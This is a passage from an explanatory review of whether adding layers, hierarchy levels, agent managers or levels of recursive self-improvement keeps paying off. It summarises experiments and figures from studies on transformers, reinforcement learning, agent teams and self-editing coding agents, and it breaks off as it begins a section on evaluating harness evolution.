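Researchers can change how the layers connect to test whether returns must diminish. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that deep layers are poorly used because the running total grows as each layer adds its output. If so, connecting the same layers differently might make them more useful.

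*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten designs at seven combinations of depth and width, from 16 wide layers to 70 narrow ones. Every network had about 400 million parameters, so deeper networks had to be narrower. Standard transformers got slightly worse as the number of layers rose from 16 to 32, with loss increasing from 2.759 to 2.782. The extra layers may still have helped, but less than the width they replaced.

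Two other designs improved with more layers. In hyper-connections, the network keeps several running totals and learns how to mix them. In full attention residuals, each layer receives a weighted mixture of all earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the input. From 16 to 32 layers, loss fell from 2.729 to 2.699 with hyper-connections and from 2.751 to 2.718 with full attention residuals. Both designs kept improving up to 70 layers. The gains are small, since a fall of 0.03 means the network gives the correct token about 3% more probability on average.

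The late layers also behaved differently in the new designs. Wang and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in the last three-quarters of each 32-layer network. In a standard transformer, skipping a layer changed a later layer's update by more than 45% in only about 1% of layer pairs. The figure was 7% with hyper-connections and 16% with full attention residuals. Swapping two layers also did much more harm in the new designs, which suggests that their layers were more specialised.

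These results suggest that depth alone doesn't explain the shrinking returns, though they don't show that every layer adds equally. The deepest networks also needed more computation, about 4.4 trillion operations to process a 4,096-token text compared with 3.0 trillion for the shallowest. They used computer chips less efficiently too, because each layer can't start until the one before it finishes. If every design used the same amount of computation, the advantage of the deepest networks would be smaller and might disappear.

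Versions of both designs that used fewer computing resources lost much of the benefit. One version of attention residuals saves results only at the end of each block of layers. In a 32-layer network, the first eight layers contributed almost nothing, because the network kept reusing its original input until the first block ended. This version did best with 20 layers. At 1.6 billion parameters, deeper networks still did better with full attention residuals, but hyper-connections no longer showed a clear benefit, perhaps because they needed more careful tuning at that size.

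*LayerRoPE* (2026) extends the comparison to 512 layers. The most common design stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, and another failed to train from 192 layers onward. LayerRoPE, a design that widens the running total, had the lowest loss at every depth tested. The 512-layer results come from one training run per design, but the earlier failures appeared even when the researchers tuned each design separately. A builder who had tried only the older designs could easily have concluded, wrongly, that adding more layers could no longer help.

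### Using the same layers again

A looped model gets more depth without more parameters by sending its running total through the same block of layers several times. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) measured how much the repetitions add by training 116 models in which a block ran once, twice, four or eight times. The models with more repetitions had smaller blocks, so every model performed 20 layers of computation.

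According to their fitted formula, running a block r times is worth r^0.46 separate blocks. An exponent of 1 would make each repetition as good as a new block, and an exponent of 0 would make repetition useless. Schwethelm and colleagues also tried hyper-connections between repetitions, which raised the exponent to 0.65, and a cheaper training method that sends corrections through only the later repetitions, which lowered it to 0.38. The exponents imply these values:

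| Times the block runs | Standard loop | With hyper-connections | With cheaper training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 blocks | 1.57 blocks | 1.30 blocks |
| 4 | 1.89 blocks | 2.46 blocks | 1.69 blocks |
| 8 | 2.60 blocks | 3.86 blocks | 2.20 blocks |

Returns diminish in every column. In the standard loop, the second run adds 0.38 of a block, but the fifth to eighth runs add only about 0.18 each. The formula sets no limit on the total gain, although Schwethelm and colleagues don't expect it to hold for unlimited repetitions. Each run takes as much computation as a new block would. Their 410-million-parameter model with four repetitions performed about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion.

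With the training method that used less computation, each repetition of the loop contributed less, but the loss improved because the computation saved allowed training on more text. Someone who looked only at the loss might conclude that the loop was working better. The same problem could affect other claims that a new method makes depth more useful.

Reusing layers might help more with reasoning than with predicting text, since some reasoning repeats the same operation. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on maths and reasoning tests, but their models were small. Csordás and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic from scratch and found that the models used later layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a model that shares layers, especially when it was trained to predict only the answers and not the questions. They examined only four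 examples by hand, so the evidence is promising but not firm. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same kind of arithmetic had little effect, which suggests that a model's use of depth may be hard to change after its main training.

### Where a thousand layers helped

The most striking gains from depth come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Networks in this field usually have only two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained much deeper ones to control simulated robots, without demonstrations to copy. The networks learned partly by predicting which situations belonged to the same attempt, which taught them which situations a robot could reach from its current one.

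The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that a robot spends near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Added steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 | 454 | 2.5 |
| Four-legged "ant" in a big maze | 61 | 441 | 380 | 7 |
| Humanoid reaching a target | 12.6 | 649 | 636 | 52 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 156 | 50 |
| Humanoid in a big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 59 | about 1,000 |

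The last row has by far the largest ratio because the shallow network almost never reached the goal, but it has the smallest gain in steps. Saying that depth helped most there would be misleading unless we specify that we mean the ratio.

The robots' behaviour changed as well. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards its target, and with 16 it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, a 64-layer network still struggled to get around the wall, but a 256-layer one learned to vault over it. Performance continued to improve up to 1,024 layers, the deepest network the researchers could afford to train. (The part that chose the robot's actions had only 512 layers, because training became unstable when it was deeper.)

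Many of the improvements came suddenly. The ant in the big maze improved sharply at 8 layers, and the humanoid in the U-shaped maze at 64. Several increases in depth can therefore help little before the next one makes a large difference, so the gains do not always shrink smoothly. If the humanoid experiment had stopped at 32 layers, more depth might have seemed unlikely to help much.

This is the best evidence here that greater depth can produce new abilities, but it doesn't show that language models would gain as much from a thousand layers. Large language models have long had more than 64 layers, so only the results beyond that depth are comparable. Adding layers also made training slower. In the U-shaped maze, training took about 3 hours with 4 layers, 17 with 64 and 134 with 1,024.

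These networks also added each layer's output to a running total, so that design doesn't always prevent deep layers from being useful. The training method made a large difference. Three standard reinforcement-learning methods gained nothing from going beyond four layers, and sometimes got worse. When the successful method had to learn from a fixed collection of past attempts, its performance fell drastically in two of three tests as depth rose from 4 layers to 64.

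To find out why depth helped when the robots gathered their own experience, the researchers let one network control the robot while a deep network and a shallow one both learned from its experience. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when a deep network was in control, but both learned equally badly when a shallow network was. Under the shallow network's control, the robot explored too little, and extra layers couldn't make up for the missing experience. A deeper network may therefore seem to bring no benefit only because its training data give the added layers nothing useful to learn.

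## Do extra levels of skills, plans or agents keep improving results?

Engineers can also add levels outside a neural network, such as a planner above a set of skills or a manager above a team of agents. An experimenter can measure what these levels add by building the same system with one, two or three of them and comparing the results. Most such comparisons stop at two to four levels, and studies of agent teams rarely include more than one manager.

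### Faster plans, but worse ones

*Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions* (Isaza, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2012) tested up to five levels of abstraction on a simulated grid of 100 by 100 squares. An agent had to reach a goal square, but each move went in the intended direction only 70% of the time. A program paired nearby squares, worked out how to get reliably from each pair to its neighbours, then treated each pair as a single place. Repeating the process on these places produced the next level. If every place were paired each time, the fifth level would have about 313 places instead of 10,000.

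The researchers also tried a "level 0", which planned as if moves never went wrong. Even without grouping any squares, it took less than 1% of the time that a leading planner needed, and its routes were only slightly worse. Higher levels were faster still, but their routes were worse.

Whether the fifth level is an improvement therefore depends on what the plan is for. Someone who cared only about the quality of the route would use no levels, but a video-game character that must move at once may be better off with a poor route now than a good one later. For each level from 0 to 5, Isaza and colleagues found settings that no other setting beat on both speed and quality.

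In theory, with enough levels, planning time grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares. In practice, the planner spent most of its time working out the last part of the route in full detail, which it had to do even with one level and which more levels couldn't speed up. Adding levels also makes the route worse. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, in hierarchies that meet certain conditions, this loss of quality grows linearly with the number of levels. If each level made a route 3% worse, for example, five would make it 15% worse. When each new level saves less time than the last but reduces quality by as much, adding another eventually stops being worthwhile.

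### Learning several levels at once

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent has to learn its levels by trial and error, whereas Isaza and colleagues' program had a complete map. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a simulated four-legged robot crossing a set of rooms. The top level chooses a place to aim for, the middle level chooses a nearer place on the way, and the bottom level moves the joints. Each level has a limited number of tries. With five each, three levels can carry out up to 125 movements, although no level has to learn a sequence longer than five.

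It is hard to train all the levels at the same time. If the robot doesn't reach the place that the top level chose, the choice may have been bad, or the lower levels may not have learned to walk yet. To solve this, Levy and colleagues recorded the place the robot actually reached as if the upper level had chosen it. Each level then learns as though the levels below it were already competent. They also penalised upper levels for choosing places that were too far away.

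Levy and colleagues compared agents with one, two and three levels on grid mazes and four simulated robot tasks. Three levels beat two in every task, and two beat one. This is good evidence that a third level can help, but it doesn't show whether the third helped as much as the second, since a strong two-level agent leaves less room for improvement. They didn't test a fourth level.

### Is it the hierarchy that helps?

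In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated what the second level does. In their four tasks, a four-legged robot had to get through a maze or push blocks. Two-level agents could learn these tasks, while "flat" (one-level) agents made almost no progress.

Nachum and colleagues then trained a flat agent on the experience that a two-level agent had collected. In three of the four tasks, it did about as well as the two-level agent, as long as its training counted rewards over several steps at a time. The hierarchy had helped mainly by improving exploration. A robot that picks a distant spot and walks there sees more of the world than one that moves its joints at random. Flat agents became competitive with the two-level ones when the researchers gave them simpler ways to explore.

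Exploration can't be the whole explanation, though, because hierarchies also help agents that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour and never explore. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) compared such agents. In one large maze, a flat agent succeeded 16% of the time and a two-level agent 90%. A flat agent that judged its moves by whether they led towards a nearby subgoal reached 55%. Zhou and Kao attribute much of the remaining gap to the training examples, since the record includes many good moves towards nearby places but few towards any particular distant one.

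They then trained an agent to reach nearby places and used it to teach a flat agent to reach distant ones. Across 20 training datasets, the flat agent matched or beat the existing methods, including hierarchical ones. The second level had helped by making learning easier, but the finished agent did not need it.

Long tasks are also hard to learn because many methods estimate how promising a situation is from their estimate for the next one, so errors build up along the chain. In a task of 4,096 steps, looking 64 steps ahead instead of one shortens the chain from 4,096 estimates to 64. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, trained standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot behaviour, about 1,000 times the usual amount. Success often levelled off far below 100%, and networks up to 35 times larger didn't solve the problem.

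Methods that shortened the chain benefited much more from the extra data. Some shortened it with a level that chose subgoals, and others simply looked further ahead.

### Three levels and beyond

In *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, de Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022) compared agents with one to four levels in small grids and mazes, running each version 200 times. Agents with more levels mostly learned to reach the goal in fewer steps. But when the researchers trained all the agents on experience from a flat agent, so that exploration couldn't explain the difference, the benefit seemed to shrink with each added level.

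Extra levels also had an odd effect early in training. With one setting of the learning method, agents took this many steps on average to find the goal for the first time:

| Levels | Open grid (20 by 20) | Maze (10 by 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,064 | 2,493 |
| 2 | 5,176 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 8,010 | 2,573 |
| 4 | 6,563 | 1,681 |

In the maze, two levels took twice as long as one, but four levels were the fastest. De Vries and colleagues attribute the delays to the levels learning at different speeds. The lower levels soon became good at reaching whatever place the top level chose, but the top level was still choosing at random, so the agent travelled efficiently to the wrong places.

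Extra levels can also do lasting harm. In *Hieros*, Mattes, Schlosser and Herbrich (2023) tried one to four levels on four Atari games, with three training runs for each version. They concluded that a single level has a significant advantage in games that are easy to predict. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against bricks, the upper level set targets that showed a higher score but left out the ball. In Frostbite, its targets were more useful because they guided the player towards building the igloo that completes a stage. By contrast, *Multi-Horizon Representations with Hierarchical Forward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent that predicts events over several time scales and did worse with only one level.

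*Hierarchical Consensus-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Cooperation Tasks* (2024) has the deepest comparison. Teams of simulated robots learned to agree on what kind of situation they were in, using one, three, five or ten layers of agreement. They did best with five layers, while ten made training more complicated and less stable.

An intermediate number of levels was also best in the calculation with a million files, but that was because extra levels meant more lists to read. Here, extra levels make the system harder to train, so a better training method might allow more of them.

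Researchers are still working on that problem for language models. An agent can write down a subgoal and then drop it too soon, or keep following it after it has stopped making sense. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes a training method that penalises both mistakes. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) instead describes a method for finding patterns in a trained model that already control long stretches of behaviour, and training those patterns directly. This worked in some cases where rewards were rare and ordinary reinforcement learning failed. A model may therefore already contain a level that engineers would otherwise try to add.

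### Programs built from other programs

Levels of skill can also build up without anyone choosing their number in advance. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021, solves problems by writing short programs. It then saves pieces that its solutions have in common as new commands, which later commands can use. For example, it learned to find the largest number in a list, used that to find the nth largest, and then used that to sort the list.

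Saved commands shorten the search. Suppose a solution takes 12 steps, each chosen from 20 basic commands. There are about 4 × 10^15 possible sequences. If five saved commands reduce the solution to four steps, there are 25 commands to choose from but only 390,625 sequences. Adding a command that the solution doesn't use would raise that to 456,976, so a library of saved commands is only worth having if later programs reuse them.

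Ellis and colleagues found that DreamCoder solved more problems when its library had more levels. That doesn't prove the levels caused the improvement, because a system that solves more problems also has more material for its library.

Language models have been less successful at building libraries for themselves. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, examined LEGO-Prover, a system that saves small mathematical results for use in later proofs, and found no case where it directly reused one. Its advantage over asking the model for a proof disappeared when both methods had the same amount of computation. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested written guides that tell agents how to do certain kinds of task. Guides written by people helped on average, but guides the models wrote for themselves didn't. So models can use good skills, but writing them seems to be harder. There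 is little point in asking what a second or third level of such skills would add until models reliably reuse the ones they write.

### When does a team beat a single agent?

The most thorough comparison of agent teams is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, though one model was no longer available for two of them. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

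- independent agents, whose answers the system joined together without checking them
- agents under a manager
- agents that discussed the task as equals
- agents with both a manager and some direct discussion

All the arrangements had the same tools and instructions and similar limits on computation. The average success rates on five of the benchmarks were:

| Task | One agent | Team with a manager | Team of equals |
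|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On the sixth benchmark, typing commands into a computer terminal, a single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time and a managed team 27.8%. Working as a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all the tasks and kinds of team, so the average is almost useless to a builder.

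Financial analysis divides naturally into parts. One agent can read the news while another studies official filings and a third studies the company's operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients into place and made the item. A team gave the recipe to one agent and had another check which ingredients were available, although every agent could already see the ingredients, and only the third agent did work that mattered.

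Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team on the software and terminal benchmarks, so a single result could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

### Why bigger teams stop helping

Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours, a team can divide it evenly, and each agent has to spend an hour talking to each of the others. A team of n agents then needs 100/n + (n − 1) hours. Five agents finish in 24 hours and ten in 19, but twenty need 24 hours again because each spends 19 hours talking.

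Kim and colleagues similarly found that a single agent took about 7 turns to finish a task, while a team of equals took 26, a managed team 28, and a team with both a manager and discussion 44. According to their fitted formula, the number of turns rises faster than the number of agents, from about 24 turns for three agents to 69 for six. With a fixed budget, this leaves each agent less for its own work.

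*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when teams of agents built web applications, the average number of tokens per agent fell with each agent added, up to about eight, and then rose. The total number of tokens rose with every agent added. A team of about eight was the most efficient by tokens per agent, but it did not necessarily produce the best applications.

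Errors are another drawback of working in teams. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and managed teams 4.4 times, compared with one agent. These figures measure the extra work that mistakes caused, which the researchers estimated from records of the agents' activity. On average, independent agents failed 63.0% of their tasks and single agents 53.4%, so the failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high. Error amplification also explained little of the difference in performance once the researchers had allowed for other features of the teams.

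*Width, Memory, and Delay* (2026) argues mathematically that agents that share a blind spot can't correct each other, however many there are. A larger group can average out random errors, but handling predictable changes in the world requires memory. A hierarchy can organise that memory, with upper levels tracking slower changes, but one strong agent with a good enough memory can do the same job. Neither memory nor extra agents can compensate for information that arrives too late.

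### Adding workers and adding a manager

Kim and colleagues' results let us roughly separate the effect of adding agents at the same level from the effect of adding a manager above them. Across all six benchmarks, a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, while independent agents working side by side succeeded 37.0% of the time. Adding a manager brought the rate back up to 46.3%.

The manager therefore raised the team's success rate by about 9 percentage points, but only to the level of a single agent. It helped on every benchmark except the terminal tasks. Letting the managed agents also talk directly to one another brought no further improvement, with a success rate of 45.2%. Coordination mistakes, such as agents misunderstanding messages, rose to 12.4%, from 1.8% with a manager alone.

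We can't credit the whole 9 points to the manager's authority, because the managed teams also had several rounds of work and somebody to check the answers, while the independent agents had neither. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) notes that studies usually compare entire systems that also differ in their instructions, roles and tools. It also cites a large study of failures in agent teams, which attributed most of them to unclear specifications and agents working at cross purposes, rather than to too little supervision. Adding another manager might not fix those problems.

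This may be why studies of managers disagree. *OrgAgent* (2026) found that teams organised like a company usually did better than both flat teams and single agents, often with fewer tokens. But its three benchmarks test reasoning about written text, and Kim and colleagues note that teams tend to do well on such questions, where votes can correct mistakes. When agents act over many steps, one agent's mistake can change the situation the others face.

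A new level can also help by coordinating skills that are already good. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), teams fought each other in a simulated shooting game. Teams with a language model choosing among learned skills won 67.0% of 1,000 games against teams trained without an upper level, which won 19.2%. The teams without an upper level were better shots, with about two kills for every death, but they lost because they coordinated badly. A "behaviour tree", a set of fixed rules for choosing what to do, worked just as well as the language model, so most of the benefit in this game could come from a very simple upper level.

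### What happens when the models improve?

A better model helped every kind of team in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The models scored from 42 to 71 on an index that combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Equal steps on the index brought roughly equal gains in success rate, with no sign of diminishing returns. This is one of the clearest linear results for a system property, although it covers only nine models and compares one set of test scores with another.

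Adding agents seems to help less as each agent gets better. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. An agent that already succeeds on most tasks has less to gain from help, but the drawbacks of coordination remain. On the software and terminal tasks, this rule correctly predicted whether extra agents would help for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It is still only a rough guide, because a team of equals did slightly better than one agent on the office tasks, where one agent already scored 62.9%. The exact threshold also depends on a statistical model that predicts less than half of the variation in performance.

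Stronger models may also work best in smaller teams. When Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents in teams of equals, and in managed teams its gains shrank beyond five. If this pattern holds, a better model could make a team unnecessary for a task where it helps today. The team might still help with harder tasks, where the better model often fails on its own.

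It isn't clear whether builders should use their best model as the manager or as a worker. In the desktop-computer experiment from the first section, a small model did much better under a strong manager than under weak ones. But when Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on web research, strong workers under a weak manager did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, strong workers under a weak manager even did better than a team of only strong models (42% compared with 32%). The value of a manager seems to depend on whether the hard part of the task is dividing up the work or doing it.

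### Who manages the managers?

Kim and colleagues' teams had at most nine agents and one tier of management, and teams that small had little need for a second tier. If one manager can look after ten agents, one tier is enough for ten workers, two tiers for a hundred and three for a thousand. A fair test of a second tier would need a job big enough for dozens of workers, like Cursor's web browser.

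Some systems have more tiers, such as the one described in *InfiAgent* (2026), which has a chief planner, specialists such as a programmer and a writer, and simpler agents that search the web or handle files. But comparing it with other research systems can't show what the middle tier adds, because the systems differ in many other ways.

Agents that organise themselves don't seem to form tall hierarchies either. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), teams of 32 or 64 agents chose their own roles, and the longest chain of agents depending on one another averaged 1.22 on the simplest tasks and 1.56 on the hardest. The quality of the work fell sharply as the tasks got harder. The longer chains might have contributed to that decline, or they might have made the work better than it would otherwise have been. To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of tiers while keeping the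 tasks, agents and budget the same.

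## Do gains continue when an AI improves the process that improves it?

In most of the experiments so far, people designed each level and decided how many to have. An AI system can do some of that work on itself. It then has up to three levels, much like Engelbart's A, B and C: a solver does tasks such as fixing software, an improver changes the solver, and a top level, which may be the improver itself, changes the improver. Researchers hope that a better improver will keep finding large gains after a fixed one has used up the easy ones.

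### Thirty doublings

An AI might become far more capable without the top level. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, counts about 30 ways for a system to improve, grouped under headings such as hardware, learning, code and goals. Turchin expects the returns on each to diminish roughly logarithmically, and so assumes each will only double the system's capability. But the doublings multiply, and 30 of them would make a system about a billion times as capable.

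The evidence that improvements multiply comes from computer chess. Adding processor cores helps a chess program less and less, and so does speeding up each core, but doing both gives the product of the two effects.

The billion depends heavily on the size of each gain, though. If each change multiplied capability by 1.5 instead of 2, the total would be about 190,000, and at 1.1 it would be about 17. Gains can also overlap, since faster hardware and more efficient code may relieve the same bottleneck. The total also rests on the assumption that the thirtieth kind of improvement is worth as much as the first. Turchin treats "ten times better" as odds of ten to one in a game, so each of the 30 doublings would add the same number of points to an Elo rating.

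A self-improving system also has to test its changes. A chess programmer told Turchin that confirming a 1% improvement takes more than 10,000 games. The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so confirming an improvement half as large takes four times as many. If gains shrink, the system must spend a growing share of its effort testing its changes.

### Does the definition assume the answer?

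Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for software that "gets better at getting better". Ordinary self-improvement soon runs out of easy changes. Yampolskiy guesses that an optimising compiler might make itself 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, then find no more improvements after a few passes. In theory, a recursive system avoids diminishing returns, and its improvements grow over time. Yampolskiy knew of no such software in 2015.

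This definition combines the claim that the improver gets better, which an experiment can check, with the claim that the gains therefore don't shrink, which doesn't follow. Suppose an improver gets 10% better every round, while the remaining improvements get 20% harder to find. Each gain is then about 92% as large as the last. If the first gain is 1 point, the total never passes 12 points, even though the improver keeps getting better.

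If recursive self-improvement is defined as producing growing gains, no experiment can find diminishing returns to it, because a system whose gains shrank wouldn't qualify. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Yampolskiy's categories to current AI. It describes the weaker kind of self-improvement as inevitably subject to diminishing returns, and concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached the stronger kind. A more useful definition would require only that the improver gets better, so that experiments could measure whether the gains grow or shrink.

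Yampolskiy also reviews reasons why such software might not get far, including a proof by Matt Mahoney about programs that rewrite themselves without outside information. Anyone who has the first version can reproduce the thousandth by running the process a thousand times, so the thousandth version contains little more information than the first version and the number 1,000. The extra information grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, reaching about 20 bits after a million. But a program can become much faster or more skilful without containing much more information, and a system that tests itself against the world receives information from outside.

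*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that editing its own improver doesn't by itself let a system find answers that a fixed procedure couldn't, because a fixed procedure can simulate the system. The editing can still greatly reduce the computation needed to find answers, which is what matters in practice.

### Early self-improving programs

The Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) started with a program that used a language model to improve other programs, then had that program rewrite its own code. The language model stayed fixed. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. Whether the self-editing helped or did harm therefore depended on the model, which the program couldn't change.

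The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and chooses which to develop further based on their scores and how many descendants they already have, so a version that looks mediocre can still lead to a better one later. Over 80 rounds, its score on a set of 50 programming tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, most of which it hadn't practised on, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so roughly two-thirds of the gain carried over.

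The language model stayed fixed, and so did a hand-written step that used the test results to choose what the agent worked on. The agent could still become a better improver, because editing its own code is a coding task. But a higher score alone can't show how much of the gain came from better self-improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes producing stronger agents from verifiably getting better at producing them.

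There are several ways to measure the second ability. *Skill∞* (2026) scores an improver by the average gain in the solvers it works on, within a fixed budget. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well a version's whole line of descendants performs. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) suggests that this ability matters because an improver that can't revise how it diagnoses failures may stall. The most direct test is to run the same system with and without its top level.

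### Switching off the top level

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that the improver could rewrite itself as well as the solver. They reasoned that adding a separate system to improve the improver would only move the problem up a level, since that system would be fixed too. The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing which versions to develop were still fixed.

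On the programming tasks, the new system did about as well as the old one, rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. Making the improver editable therefore brought no clear benefit in coding. Zhang and colleagues then ran 100 rounds on two other jobs. One was predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and the other was writing the reward rules for training a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median scores from five runs, on tests kept separate from the practice tasks:

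| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Improver frozen in its original form | 0 | 0.213 |
| Fixed improver that people tailored to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Improver free to change | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Freezing the improver removed the whole gain on paper review and about half of it on robot rewards. But the original improver was very basic, and the starting agent scored 0 on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The self-editing improver's lead over the one people had tailored could be due to chance. So the top level did work that people would otherwise have had to do, but there is little evidence that it did it better.

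The best evidence that the improver had improved comes from testing it on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. Zhang and colleagues froze each improver and gave it 50 rounds to build a better grader. The original improver's best graders scored 0, while the transferred agents produced graders that scored 0.630. Transferring only the learned improver gave a gain of 0.620, and transferring only the learned solver gave 0.100. The learned improvers had written their own tools for tracking scores and recording which changes had worked.

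Most of this advantage disappeared over longer runs. After 200 rounds in which the improver could keep changing, agents that started with a learned improver scored 0.640, compared with 0.610 for agents that started from scratch. That difference could be due to chance. Agents with frozen learned improvers had reached 0.630 in 50 rounds, so letting the improvers keep changing for 200 rounds added almost nothing. A better improver made progress much faster, but it may not have raised the level at which progress stopped.

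### Gains by round

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that could change the scaffold of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, or retrain the model on its own generated data. A middle level chose which kind of change to make next and could revise how each kind worked. After every round, a top-level agent rewrote the middle level's instructions. The paper compared the gains in each round with and without this top level.

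The first round was the same for both versions. From the second round on, one version kept the original improver and the other used the rewritten one. The average gains on four benchmarks of coding, science and maths, in percentage points, were:

| Round | Original improver | Rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| 3 and 4 together | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
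| Total | 20.7 | 26.2 |

The top level added 5.5 points in total and delayed the flattening by about one round, but gains shrank quickly with or without it. The points it added fell from 2.3 in the second round to 0.7 in the fifth, although the updated improver's gain grew relative to the original's, from about one and a half times as large to twice as large. Only the second round compares the two improvers on the same system. After that, the updated improver was working on a better system, which probably had fewer easy faults left to fix.

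Limited room for improvement on the tests can't fully explain the slowdown. The average score started at about 40% and reached only about 66% with the rewritten improver, although the science and maths tests had less room for improvement than the coding tests.

Tan and colleagues also ran three rounds on six leading models, changing only their scaffolds. The average score on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer-terminal tasks, rose from 80.0% to 91.3%, with successive gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. Here the scores did get close to the maximum, but the gains also shrank as a share of the remaining failures. The first round removed more than a third of the failures, the second 22% of those left, and the third 12%.

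### One good rewrite out of six

Improving the improver can also be harder than improving the solver. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, tried both with a simulated robot arm. A fixed language model controlled the arm. The improver rewrote the rules and facts that the model read before each task, and the system kept a rewrite only if it helped on separate trials. The top level rewrote the improver's instructions.

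Yang and Xu tested the arm on 99 trials of task types the system had never practised. It succeeded 42 times with its starting rules, and 60 to 84 times with the rules produced by five runs of the improver. Most of the gain came with the first or second accepted change, after which new candidates were no better than the existing rules.

The improved rules mainly helped the model do more with each request. Yang and Xu had allowed it only 14 requests per task, because with no limit it already solved almost every task. With 20 requests, the model succeeded 68 times with the starting rules and 83 to 89 times with the improved ones, a much smaller advantage than with 14. The possible gain from self-improvement can therefore depend on how tightly the experimenter limits the system.

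At the top level, the first three rewrites of the improver's instructions all failed. They had filled up with tips about this particular arm instead of advice on how to learn. Yang and Xu then banned any mention of the robot's parts, tools or movements, and one of the next three rewrites passed. They compared it with the original instructions in three new runs each:

| Run | Successes with original instructions | Successes with rewritten instructions |
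|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 79 |
| 2 | 82 | 84 |
| 3 | 42 | 66 |

The best results are almost the same, but the rewritten instructions seem to have made a good result more likely. This is uncertain, because with so few runs a difference this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

A better improver may have little to add when the available evidence already points to the right repair. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes two improvers that shared no code but used the same kind of evidence and the same procedure. They raised the score on 86 tasks by 9 to 12 points, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation between identical runs. Both made the same repair in response to the same sixteen failures. If this is typical, finding new kinds of evidence may help more than adding another level of improvement.

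### Better design, or more attempts?

A self-improving system makes many attempts at its practice tasks, so some of its apparent improvement may come from the extra attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench with three models, giving each method five attempts per task and letting it check its answers against tests.

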